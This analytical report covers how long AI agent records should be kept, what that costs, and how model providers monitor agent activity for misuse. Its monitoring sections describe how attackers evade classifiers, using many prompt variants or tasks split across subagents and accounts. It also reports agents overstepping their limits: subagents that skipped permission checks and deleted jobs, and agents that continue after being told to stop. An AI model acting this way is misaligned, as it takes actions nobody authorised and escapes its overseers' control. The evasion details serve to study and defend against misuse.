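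€5,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/60 × e^(−t/60)

This value is about 8.3 cents on the first day and 0.4 cents on day 180. If there is a 5% chance each year that a thief copies the archive, each stolen run causes €10 of harm, and storage costs a trivial amount, then keeping the record costs about 0.15 cents a day. The value falls below the cost on about day 241, so the manufacturer should delete the record after eight months.

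All of these inputs are invented, but some affect the period much more than others. Doubling the record's value from €5,000 to €10,000 lengthens the period only from 241 to 283 days, while doubling the mean delay from 60 to 120 days lengthens it to 399. If the transcript contains something like medical details, so that exposure does €100 of harm instead of €10, the period shrinks to 108 days. A company can roughly estimate the value of its evidence, but it should put more effort into finding out how late its own errors come to light.

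Comparing the value and cost of keeping a record one day at a time works only if the chance of needing it falls steadily. With the bearings supplier, that chance is close to zero for the first 30 days and then jumps, so a company that compared day by day would delete the record on day one. The company has to compare the value of keeping the record for the whole remaining period with the cost. The same is true of a record that nobody will want until the annual audit.

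The example also assumes that a record is worth the same whenever someone needs it. In the fraud data that Porte Brown reports, the median loss was $40,000 for schemes caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. A record may be worth most in the rare cases that are discovered late, which is a reason to keep at least part of it longer than the calculation suggests.

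Deciding whose value and whose harm to count is harder. The transcript is worth something to the supplier even if it proves the manufacturer's fault, and a leak would hurt the employee and the supplier as well as the manufacturer. A manufacturer that counted only its own interests could delete the transcript too soon, which legal minimums correct for, or keep it too long, which storage limitation corrects for.

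### Time for claims

The manufacturer can stop deleting the relevant records if it finds the wrong payment itself or the supplier complains promptly, and it may have to stop once it can anticipate a lawsuit. The extra time for claims covers people who noticed the harm but said nothing at the time, and regulators that open a case without warning.

The European Union's new regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years to fine the companies it supervises. The period runs from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could therefore face a case four and a half years later. Ku and Siddiqui contrast the six months for logs with the ten years that Article 18 requires a provider to keep its technical documentation. In year five, an authority could still read the documentation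 of how the system was supposed to work, but might not have the logs of what it did.

By then the authority might not be able to rerun the agent either, because the model may no longer be available. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model with the replacement recommended by its hosting company, Groq, on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The replacement reversed 19 of the old model's decisions. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the reversals. Even so, a rerun on the replacement would be poor evidence of what the old model would have done, so the stored record matters more once the old model is unavailable.

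This still doesn't justify keeping every transcript for five years, which would be hard to reconcile with storage limitation. Most payment claims depend on a few facts: who asked for the order, who approved it, which company the agent paid, how much, and when. The manufacturer can keep those facts, and the identifiers that connect them, for as long as a claim is possible, and delete the rest sooner.

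### Three published approaches

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of its guidance for companies that build agents, recommends a separate retention period for each type of log. It recommends keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the rules that apply. According to AWS, this costs much less than keeping all logs for the same long period.

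Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* is part of a toolkit for controlling agents. It sets three years for audit log entries, policy decisions and approvals, five years for incident reports, and 90 days for session snapshots and technical traces. A legal hold overrides the schedule. An active investigation extends retention until one year after the investigation ends, and the company keeps a note of each deletion for a year. The policy attributes the EU's six-month minimum to Article 12(2), but the rule is in Articles 19 and 26(6), so a company that adopts the policy should check its legal references. All the periods are minimums, so a company that holds personal data still has to work out when it must delete that data.

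Suppose the bearings supplier complains on day 45. Under AWS's guidance, the manufacturer would still have the operational logs if it had chosen to keep them for 90 days, but not if it had chosen 30. Under Microsoft's schedule, which keeps them for 90 days, it would still have them. If the manufacturer discovers a year later that the agent has been paying a fraudster, Microsoft's schedule would leave it with the audit entries and the approvals but probably not the directory's replies or the model's reasoning, so it could prove who received the money but would struggle to explain why the agent chose that company.

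Both schedules set the shortest periods for the material that best explains an error. That material is bulky and full of personal details, which are good reasons to delete it early, but a company should know that doing so makes errors harder to explain. Removing personal data before writing the log, as AWS advises, can cause a similar problem. If one of the two similarly named suppliers is a sole trader, a privacy filter might delete the name that would show how the agent confused them.

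Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that companies can extend. They modelled it on Anthropic's practice in 2025, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if the company detected a violation of its usage policies. They don't say how long the default should be. Riskier settings would justify a longer default even if nobody has reported a problem. These include online purchases, help with financial decisions, and access to material such as weapons-related content.

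### Slow harms and sensitive data

One objection to a fixed retention period is that it suits neither slow harms nor sensitive data. For example, 90 days is too short to cover a fraud that lasts a year, but a medical detail that the agent never needed to copy shouldn't be kept at all. The usual reply is that setting different periods for different classes of record, and extending them when certain events occur, solves both problems.

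Extension works well if something looks wrong early. Suppose the manufacturer keeps every transcript for 30 days and regularly compares the agent's payments with a list of approved suppliers. The check flags 2% of all runs before day 30, including half of the bad ones, and the manufacturer keeps those transcripts for 180 days. On the 60-day curve, it would still have the transcript for 67% of incidents when someone discovered them, compared with 39% if it kept everything for 30 days and 95% if it kept everything for 180. It would store about 33 days' worth of transcripts at any time, instead of the 180 days' worth needed to keep everything that long.

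Extending a record's retention period works only if a person or system detects a problem before the record expires. If the extension starts only when the harm is discovered, it can't recover records that have already expired. Extension therefore does little for slow harms with no early signs, such as fraud by someone who gets onto the approved list.

The agent's own actions make a more dependable trigger. The platform knows on the day itself that the agent has sent a payment, and it can move that run into a longer tier without waiting for a suspicion. This is close to what Ezell and colleagues suggest for riskier settings. For the manufacturer, the result might look like this:

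| Class of record | Main purpose | Period | What extends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug output | Fixing faults | 14 days | An open fault |
| Transcripts of runs with no payment | Investigating errors | 90 days | A complaint or a failed check |
| Transcripts of runs with a payment | Investigating wrong payments and fraud | 12 months | A dispute or an investigation |
| Request, approval, payee, amount and identifiers | Audits and claims | As long as a claim is possible | A legal hold |

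The 12-month period for payment runs matches PCI DSS and is the top of CNIL's normal range. If frauds last as long as those in ACFE's data, the transcripts would cover the full length of about half of them. The manufacturer could defend a longer period if it had evidence that frauds against it take longer to detect, but a general fear of fraud probably wouldn't satisfy a privacy regulator.

Tiers do less to protect sensitive data, particularly if they differ only in the kind of storage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "hot" storage for logs that people need to search quickly and cheaper "cold" storage for the rest. A thief who reaches the cold storage still gets the same personal details. The Directorate and its partners also note that many systems overwrite old logs when space runs out, so logs can be kept for less time than the policy states.

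Keeping less of the sensitive content helps more. According to Mondaq, CNIL advises that tools that filter employees' web traffic should not retain the content of requests unless they detect something malicious. An agent platform could likewise keep the full text of tool replies only when a check fails. It could also store a reference to a document instead of a copy, provided that the document still exists, unchanged, when an investigator needs it.

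A retention period is hardest to choose for harms that emerge slowly and can be detected only with sensitive data. If a hiring agent slightly favours men, no single decision may look wrong. The pattern appears only after thousands of applications, and finding it requires the applicants' personal details. One option is to keep complete records for a random sample, say 2% of applications for two years, and to let very few people read them. With 20,000 applications, that would be 400 records, enough to reveal a large bias but perhaps not a slight one. An applicant who complained after 18 months would also have only a 2% chance that her complete record had been kept.

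## How much data agents produce and what it costs to keep

Keeping the logs of 1.8 million agent runs for 180 days can cost about $40 or about $200,000 a month at list prices, depending mostly on how often the logs repeat the same text and which kind of service stores them.

### Why agent logs repeat themselves

Because the platform usually resends a run's history, a log of complete requests repeats the early steps many times. If each step adds d tokens, the request at step k contains k·d tokens. Storing all n requests in full therefore takes

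d + 2d + … + nd = d·n(n+1)/2 tokens,

while storing only what is new at each step takes d·n. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same formula for the input tokens that a model provider bills. The full log is (n+1)/2 times as large as the log of new content, which is 5.5 times for a chat of ten turns and 100.5 times for an agent run of 200 steps.

Suppose each of the purchasing agent's 200 steps adds 1,500 tokens, at about 4 bytes a token. The full log of one run then contains 30.15 million tokens, or 121 MB. The new content is 300,000 tokens, or 1.2 MB.

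Trimming the history slows this growth. If the platform never sent more than 100,000 tokens at once, the full log would shrink to about 67 MB. But platforms have a financial reason not to trim too often. Model providers discount the opening part of a request if it is identical to the opening of the previous request. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that shortening an early turn makes the provider bill that turn and everything after it again.

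The platform might handle 10,000 such runs a day for all its customers. If it keeps each run's record for 180 days, roughly the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, it holds records of 1.8 million runs at any time. These take up 217 TB in full or 2.2 TB without the repetition.

### How large real records are

The figure of 1,500 tokens a step is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. When the context grew between steps, the average increase was 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The requests contained 54.9 billion tokens in total, but only about 617 million of these were new content from users, tools and models. A log of every request in full would be roughly 90 times as large as a log of the new content, close to the ratio in the example.

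The purchasing agent's 200 steps are less typical. In the median session, 15 steps followed a tool result, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. Because the size of a full log grows with the square of the session's length, the few very long sessions account for most of the volume. At 4 bytes a token, the full log of the average session would take about 51 MB, a little under half of the purchasing agent's 121 MB. A session of 16 steps at 1,500 tokens each would take 0.8 MB.

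Other measurements are lower. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that the context at the end of a Claude Code session averaged 62,309 tokens, about a fifth of what the purchasing agent accumulates. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) counts 1.0 million tokens across all requests for one coding problem, which would be about 4 MB. So 217 TB is probably too high for a platform with an ordinary mix of work. It would be too high by a factor of two if the platform's customers resemble Zhu and colleagues' developers, and by much more if most runs are short.

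The closest real case is a company's agent for preparing supply-chain quotes, which *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured. One task with 184 model calls left 131 MB on disk. The agent software's own records took up 79 MB and the finished work 2.6 MB, and input files made up most of the rest. That task was unusually heavy; the median across the eight audited tasks was 715 KB.

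Yu and colleagues also gave identical tasks to eight frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Each task consisted of five questions about 600 KB of documents. LangGraph, which saves a snapshot of the history at each step, kept 5.10 MB per task. The OpenAI Agents SDK, which adds each message to its log once, kept 0.33 MB. Either record could be used to rebuild the conversation the model had received at any step. CrewAI kept 0.32 MB, but its record couldn't be used to do this. SmolAgents kept no record, though it answered every question correctly.

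The size of a record is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence, and an agent can work well without leaving a record. Frameworks also differ more in record size on longer runs. When the task was to reread the same 2 KB file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 MB, while frameworks that limited the history left 1.4 to 36.4 MB.

### The monthly bill

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists ordinary object storage, the cheap bulk storage that cloud companies rent out, at a rate that works out to about $0.020 per GiB (about 1.07 GB) a month. At that rate, the platform's 217 TB would cost about $4,040 a month and the 2.2 TB about $40.

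Engineers usually want to search their logs as well. Elastic, which sells a searchable log service, charges at least $0.07 for each GB it takes in and $0.017 a month for each GB it keeps. Tracing services also display each run step by step for debugging. Braintrust's *plans and limits* lists a charge of $3 per GB for data beyond the Pro plan's monthly allowance. Keeping data longer than the included 30 days, for up to 180 days, costs another $0.50 per GB a month.

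The table applies these list prices to 10,000 runs a day. A platform of this size would probably negotiate a discount.

| Item | Every request in full | New content only |
|---|---|---|
| Data held after 180 days | 217 TB | 2.2 TB |
| Object storage, per month | $4,040 | $40 |
| Searchable logs (Elastic), per month | $6,220 | $62 |
| Tracing service (Braintrust), ingestion per month | $108,500 | $1,070 |
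| Tracing service (Braintrust), retention beyond 30 days, per month | $90,500 | $900 |
| Sending the whole archive to another company once | $20,900 | $240 |

The tracing service's ingestion charge is the largest cost in both columns, at about 27 times the cost of plain storage. It doesn't depend on the retention period, so the platform pays the same amount even if it deletes the data the next day.

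Screenshots can take up more storage than text. If the purchasing agent worked through a web browser and saved a 500 KB screenshot at each step, the images would add 100 MB to every run, even if the platform stored each one only once. In total, that would be another 180 TB, or about $3,350 a month in object storage. If the platform had reduced its text bill to $40, images would account for almost all of its storage costs.

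Downloading the full 121 MB record of a single run, the bearings order, would cost the manufacturer about a cent. Moving the whole archive out of Google's cloud would cost as much as storing it for five months, which matters if the platform changes storage suppliers or has to give everything to a custodian.

Some services charge by the number of events rather than their size. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists a rate of $8 per 100,000 extra units before volume discounts. Each trace, each observation within it and each evaluation score counts as one unit. If the platform logs a model call and a tool call at every step, it uses 401 units per run and pays about $9,600 a month. Removing repeated text doesn't lower the bill, but logging fewer steps does, so customers have a financial incentive to keep incomplete records.

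A limit on the number of logs can also cut retention short. Cloudflare offers a gateway that sits between an application and its models, and paid accounts on its older storage scheme can keep up to 10 million logs per gateway. A gateway handling two million model calls a day would reach that limit in five days, regardless of its retention policy.

### Storing the same run in less space

Deduplication removes repeated content without deleting any step. A program cuts the records into blocks, computes a hash of each block (a short fingerprint of its content), stores each distinct block once, and replaces every repeat with a reference to the stored copy. Yu and colleagues built such a store and tested it on records from the seven frameworks that kept any. The store reduced the size of the records by factors of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed the checks when restored.

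A deduplication program has to read the records' format to find the repeats. When Yu and colleagues searched LangGraph's raw database files for duplicate blocks, they found almost none, because the database splits long texts across pages at different points. When they extracted the text first, they found that the average byte was stored about 12 times. A platform that relies on its storage system's general deduplication may therefore save very little space.

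Deduplication complicates deletion. If two runs share a block that contains the employee's name, deleting one run must leave the block in place for the other, so the name remains until no run refers to that block. Sharing blocks between customers also carries a risk, since testing whether a block already exists could reveal what another customer has stored. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate store for each customer, which reduces the savings.

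Logging only the new content from the start achieves much the same reduction, but the log must also record any changes to the history. Suppose the platform replaced the directory's reply from step 60 with a summary at step 120. A log of only new content would still contain the original reply, and an investigator might assume that the model could see both company names when it chose the payee at step 190. Logs also often omit the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. Of the six frameworks whose records allowed Yu and colleagues to rebuild the conversation, only two stored the system prompt. LangGraph had none in their tests, and the other three kept it in the program's code, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

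Ordinary compression can shrink the data further. The program zstd reduced LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, compared with 0.50 MB for the deduplicated store, because it also shortens text that is similar but not identical. Reading any part of such an archive requires unpacking all of it, so it suits old records better than those an engineer searches every day.

Cold storage has a lower monthly rate, but providers charge fees when someone reads the data or deletes it early. Google's archive class costs about $0.0012 per GiB a month, which would reduce the $4,040 bill to about $240. But it has a minimum charge of 365 days, so a platform that deletes records after 180 days pays roughly twice that amount. The cheapest class of AWS's *Amazon S3* has a 180-day minimum, so the same platform avoids the early-deletion fee only if it puts the records there immediately. If it moves them on day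 30 and deletes them on day 180, it pays until day 210.

Charges on small files can exceed the savings from archive storage. The new content of one step is about 6 KB, but AWS adds 40 KB of billable metadata to every object in its cheapest class. Google charges $0.05 for every 1,000 files written to its archive class. If the platform wrote each step as a separate file, it would pay $3,000 a month in writing fees to avoid a $40 storage bill. Packing each run into one file reduces the fees to $15, but then removing one person's details requires rewriting the file, which Google bills as an early deletion.

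### Keeping only some runs, or only traces of them

Sampling deletes whole runs. If the platform keeps a random 1% of runs, there is a 1% chance that it still has the record of the bearings order when the supplier complains. The odds improve only slowly when a fault recurs. Suppose a fault affects one run in 100,000, which makes 18 bad runs in 180 days. The chance of having kept at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. It would take 299 bad runs to raise that chance to 95%.

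A random sample works much better for common problems. The platform's 1% sample would contain 18,000 runs, enough to estimate the rate of a fault that affects 2% of runs to within about 0.2 percentage points. The sample can help engineers improve the agent, but it can't replace a record of what happened to a particular customer.

Sampling may not save money compared with removing repeated content. A 1% sample of complete requests takes up 2.2 TB, the same as the new content from all runs combined. A platform considering sampling to save space should deduplicate first.

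Keeping all the runs that produced an error would not save the record of the bearings order, because the payment went through and every service reported success. AWS warns that logging only errors makes it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events, and this order would leave no log at all. A rule that keeps every run with a payment would save the record.

Hashes take up almost no space. A 32-byte hash for each of the 200 steps adds 6.4 KB per run, or about 12 GB for all 1.8 million runs, which costs around 20 cents a month to store. The platform could delete the directory's reply, keep its hash, and later check whether the directory's copy matches what the agent received. If the directory has also deleted its copy, the hash is useless because the text can't be recovered from it.

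A summary stays readable, but the person or program writing it has to guess which details will matter. "Found the supplier in the directory and paid the invoice" is a fair summary of the bearings run, though it omits the second company with nearly the same name.

### Who pays when the customer holds the records

A model provider that stores logs itself pays for the storage and can recover the cost through its prices. If the customer stores the logs instead, the customer pays for storage as a separate bill. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which customers can keep the data used for misuse monitoring in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider bills the customer for storage, reads, writes and data transfer.

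At Google's rates, a platform with 10,000 runs a day would pay about $670 a month to store 30 days of complete requests. If the monitoring system read all of it once over the public internet, the transfer would add about $3,800, though transfers within the same cloud location are free. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also needs staff to review alerts, which would probably be the bigger expense.

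The company that pays to store an agent's records may not control how large they are. When Yu and colleagues replayed the same run through seven frameworks, the largest stored record was 6.7 times the size of the smallest. A manufacturer that takes custody of its agent's records pays to store them in the format the platform chose, so its contract should require an export without the repeated data.

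### Whether cost justifies deleting early

Cost is a weak reason to delete text records early. If the platform stored only new content and deleted it after 30 days instead of 180, it would save about $34 a month. Even the full log costs much less to keep than the run it records. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus, the input alone for one 200-step run would cost about $17, even with the discount for repeated text applied to nearly all of it. Keeping the complete requests from that run for 180 days costs 1.3 cents.

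Cost is a better argument against keeping everything in a tracing service. LangChain's *manage spend*, a guide for users of its tracing service LangSmith, shows a bill of nearly $8,000 for two weeks, mostly for extending retention to 400 days. But the customer can move older records to object storage, which costs a fraction as much. Some LangSmith features extend retention automatically, so the customer should also check which ones do. According to LangChain's *usage and billing*, a trace's inputs and outputs stay indefinitely if someone adds them to a dataset.

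The cost of keeping screenshots is harder to dismiss, because they can't be deduplicated as easily as text and may be the only evidence of what a browser agent saw. A platform could reasonably keep them for less time than the text, or save only those taken just before a payment or another irreversible action.

The records also take a long time to read. The 300,000 new tokens in the bearings run correspond to roughly 225,000 words of English, or about 15 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A company that keeps records for longer may have more to search and review in a dispute, which adds to the cost of retention. Good indexing reduces that cost, but the company can avoid it entirely only by deleting the records and losing the evidence in them.

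The harm a leak could do is a stronger reason for deleting early than the cost of storage. On the theft figures assumed earlier for the purchasing agent, the expected harm is nearly 20 times the cost of storing the complete requests and almost 2,000 times that of storing only the new content. Yu and colleagues likewise consider the obligations that come with retained data more important than the price of disk space. A company that cites storage costs to justify a 30-day limit on text should therefore have to disclose those costs.

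## How model providers review agent activity for misuse

When a model provider checks its records for misuse, software does nearly all of the reading, and employees see only a small share of the records. The provider can keep records that the software flags as suspicious for years instead of weeks.

### From a request to a suspension

Anthropic and OpenAI describe a process that goes roughly like this:

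1. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise forbidden uses, check each request and each reply. OpenAI runs them in real time on text, images and audio. Where the provider keeps a log, it stores the results with the prompt and the output.
2. Other software searches the stored records for patterns across sessions and accounts. The records usually remain available to it for up to 30 days.
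3. If either check finds something suspicious, the software flags it, and the provider may keep the flagged content for longer.
4. An approved employee may read the flagged content and decide whether the flag was right. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, each reading adds an entry to an access log.
5. The provider acts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible penalties, and providers report some cases to the authorities. Investigators may also write up what they found. Anthropic produced a summary for each of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

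The first step doesn't require stored text, so it can run even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safeguards for those customers check each interaction separately. The second step requires stored text, but newer arrangements let the customer store it instead of the provider.

An investigation can also start with a tip from outside the provider. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how the company found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Such a tip is much less useful if the provider has already deleted the relevant sessions.

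### How long a flag extends retention

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years instead of the usual 30 days, and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same two limits for consumers. *Beyond Training* reports a 90-day period for Google's Vertex AI. OpenAI may keep data beyond its usual 30 days if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm, but it doesn't say how much longer.

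OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption from these logs for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. After notifying the customer in writing, it may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag on those models. It keeps images of suspected child abuse for manual review under every arrangement.

After the second year, Anthropic's two limits allow it to keep a score that marks a session as a violation, but not the text that would show whether the score was right. A score reveals less than a transcript, so there is a privacy case for keeping it longer, but a customer who wanted to contest it in year four would have little evidence to use.

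If a classifier had wrongly flagged the purchasing agent's run, the model provider might still have its copy when the unpaid bearings supplier complained on day 45, which could help the supplier.

### Misuse that spans many requests

A single request often doesn't reveal what someone is trying to do. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which a person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask both questions for good reasons.

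A large number of similar requests can be evidence of misuse. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 would work about 95% of the time. A system that judged each request separately would block almost all of them but would not detect that they belonged to one campaign.

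Agents make it easier to split a harmful job into parts, because software does the splitting. Anthropic's September report describes an operation against roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, healthcare, government and other fields. The operators spoke Chinese, and Anthropic identified two as undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents that ran in parallel. One subagent's session might contain only a routine technical task that paid security testers also do. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so each session could resume where the last had stopped. They obtained students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. Anthropic banned the accounts.

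Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes an earlier campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

Propaganda can be even harder to recognise from a single request. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that produced short comments and political cartoons criticising American trade policy. Many people with no link to such a campaign also draw cartoons about tariffs. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a French advertising agency used one account to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles. Many would have looked like ordinary partisan writing, but the agency also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences,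 which a reviewer could see only by comparing the articles.

Comparing sessions can also protect the customer. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and anyone who steals it can run agents in that customer's name and at its expense. The September report describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacker who relied on stolen keys for a month. If someone stole the orchestration platform's key, the model provider would see a few strange sessions among thousands of purchase orders. Anthropic has caught several attacks on customers through stolen keys or accounts only by examining many requests together, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report on ai.rud.is.

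These cases make a good argument for comparing sessions, but a weaker one for any particular retention period. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it doesn't say how many days of records each investigation needed. The cases also don't directly support the 30-day rule for Covered Models, because all the misuse in the September report took place on older or smaller models, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. Anthropic argues for the rule as a precaution, on the grounds that more capable models could do more harm and it wants to be able to see patterns before that happens.

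Records kept for only thirty days also can't show how a longer campaign began. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models for different stages of an operation, so each provider may see only its own part.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

The same monitoring can detect agents that do things nobody asked them to do. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes this from deliberate misuse and gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI's example is an agent that carries on after the user tells it to stop.

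Closing the account is a sensible response to misuse, because the user intends the harm. If an agent oversteps, however, its user may be innocent, and closing the account would punish the victim. The provider should instead alert the customer and correct the model.

Recognising overstepping also requires different evidence. A reviewer has to compare what the user authorised with what the agent did, and the model provider may be missing part of the authorisation, such as a manager's approval by phone. The deployer is better placed to judge, if it has kept the transcript.

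ai.rud.is recounts an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the subagents' activity from the deletion, because neither its logging nor its automated monitoring covered these agents. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

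### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 100 million sessions a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then produces:

- 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 true flags
- 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false flags

Fewer than 1% of the sessions the classifier flags are malicious, even though it is very accurate by ordinary standards. Harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

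If an employee spent five minutes on each flag, the month's flags would take about 8,400 hours, or full-time work for about 50 people. Reviewers would read about 100 sessions from innocent customers for each malicious one. If the provider kept every flagged session for two years, it would eventually hold about 2.4 million innocent sessions and 24,000 malicious ones. Two years is Anthropic's maximum, so it could delete a session as soon as a reviewer clears it, but it doesn't promise to do so on its retention pages.

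Catching every malicious session would add only ten true flags a month. Reducing the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare 90,000 innocent sessions from being flagged, so a provider that cares about privacy should reduce false flags first.

Looking across sessions also helps here. Suppose the 100 million sessions come from a million accounts with 100 sessions each, and ten of them produce all the malicious sessions. If the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find all ten, along with about 150 innocent accounts. About one in 16 of the reviewed accounts is malicious, compared with one in 102 of the flagged sessions.

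This wrongly assumes that false flags fall at random. A security researcher may trigger the classifier every day, so false flags cluster in the same accounts. Attackers can also spread their sessions across accounts. If the 1,000 malicious sessions came from 1,000 different accounts, only about five would reach three flags. Providers therefore try to link accounts as well as sessions.

A provider can count flags by storing only an account number and a score, without keeping any text. That is a fair objection to storing every prompt for 30 days. But some campaigns consist of requests that look harmless individually and produce no flags. To find those campaigns, software has to go back to the text, or at least to a summary detailed enough to raise its own privacy problems.

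### Who may read the records, and who can check

By default, none of Anthropic's employees can read the conversations it retains under the 30-day rule. A few approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example after a flag, and they can't suppress or change the log of what they opened. When Anthropic announced the rule in June 2026, it pledged not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. Lebovic's Hacker News discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes the pledge.

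Outsiders can check very little of this:

| Stated limit | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Only approved reviewers read flagged content | Nothing directly |
| Reviewers can't alter the access log | Eligible customers can get audit logs of access; the public can't |
| Deletion after 30 days, with exceptions | Nothing directly |
| No training of new Claude models on the data | Almost nothing: a customer could plant an unusual phrase and test later models for it, but a model can learn from text without repeating it |

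The audit logs are the most useful of these protections, but Anthropic's own systems write them. Customers can see the logged accesses but have to trust that the log is complete. An independent auditor could test whether it is. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy page referred readers to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls against them, but the current version doesn't mention it.

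Much of what outsiders know about failures comes from the providers themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is based on Anthropic's own risk report, which also revised an earlier safety assessment. Publishing the mistake is some evidence of candour, but no customer could have found it on their own.

### Confidentiality, mistakes and mission creep

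Some customers can't let any of a provider's employees read their records. Anthropic acknowledges that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from its 30-day retention requirement for enterprises after they objected. Under the replacement, software sends flags about possible misuse to the customer, whose own staff review them. This suits a bank worried about stolen keys, but it would do little against the operation with fifty targets, because the attackers were the account holders.

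Less human review can also mean more mistakes, because human reviewers can clear false flags, as Anthropic notes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true error rate could be well above 0.4%, since many people who lose an account never appeal. These figures are also hard to relate to misuse by agents, because they include bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

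A mistaken suspension does more damage when the account runs agents. The model provider's customer may be the orchestration platform and not the manufacturer, so suspending that account could stop the agents of every company on the platform. If an appeal takes a week, a factory could be unable to purchase supplies for that long, while a chatbot user would only be inconvenienced. Unless the harm is imminent, the provider would usually do better to warn the platform first, with enough detail to identify the session.

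Mission creep is harder to rule out because "safety" can cover many uses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. The permitted aims include better detection of harmful content and AI safety research. The June pledge is stricter about new Claude models, but its wording leaves room to train classifiers on the retained data. Anthropic can reply that classifiers need examples of real misuse, and that better classifiers mean fewer innocent people under review. That is reasonable, but on the figures above nearly all flagged sessions are innocent, so they would make up most of the training material unless reviewers removed them first. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic excludes even classifier training when customers hold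 the monitoring data themselves, so a stricter promise is evidently possible.

Providers could answer part of the privacy objection without revealing anyone's prompts. Anthropic already publishes its bans and appeals. If it also published how many sessions its employees read and how many of those were harmless, customers could judge how much innocent work the review exposes for each case of misuse it finds.

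## Services that promise to keep nothing, and monitoring on storage the customer holds

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a model provider keeps no copy of a request or its answer, with some exceptions. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models so that it could look for misuse across many requests. After customers objected, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system in which the customer can store the text while software checks it. These systems keep the provider's employees from reading customers' work, but they leave most of the evidence of any harm with the customer, which may have caused it.

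### What the promise covers

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers qualify for zero data retention. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, so a customer with several Anthropic organisations has to arrange it for each one. OpenAI doesn't offer it on consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

An approved customer still doesn't get ZDR for everything it does, because the arrangement applies only to certain endpoints and features. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists. For agents, these are the entries that matter most:

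| What the agent uses | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests to the model | Eligible | Eligible |
| Hosted agent sessions | Not eligible; stored until deleted | Not eligible; stored until deleted |
| Stored conversations | Not eligible; stored until deleted | Not eligible; in memory for up to an hour after last use |
| Batches of requests | Not eligible; stored until deleted | Not eligible; 29 days |
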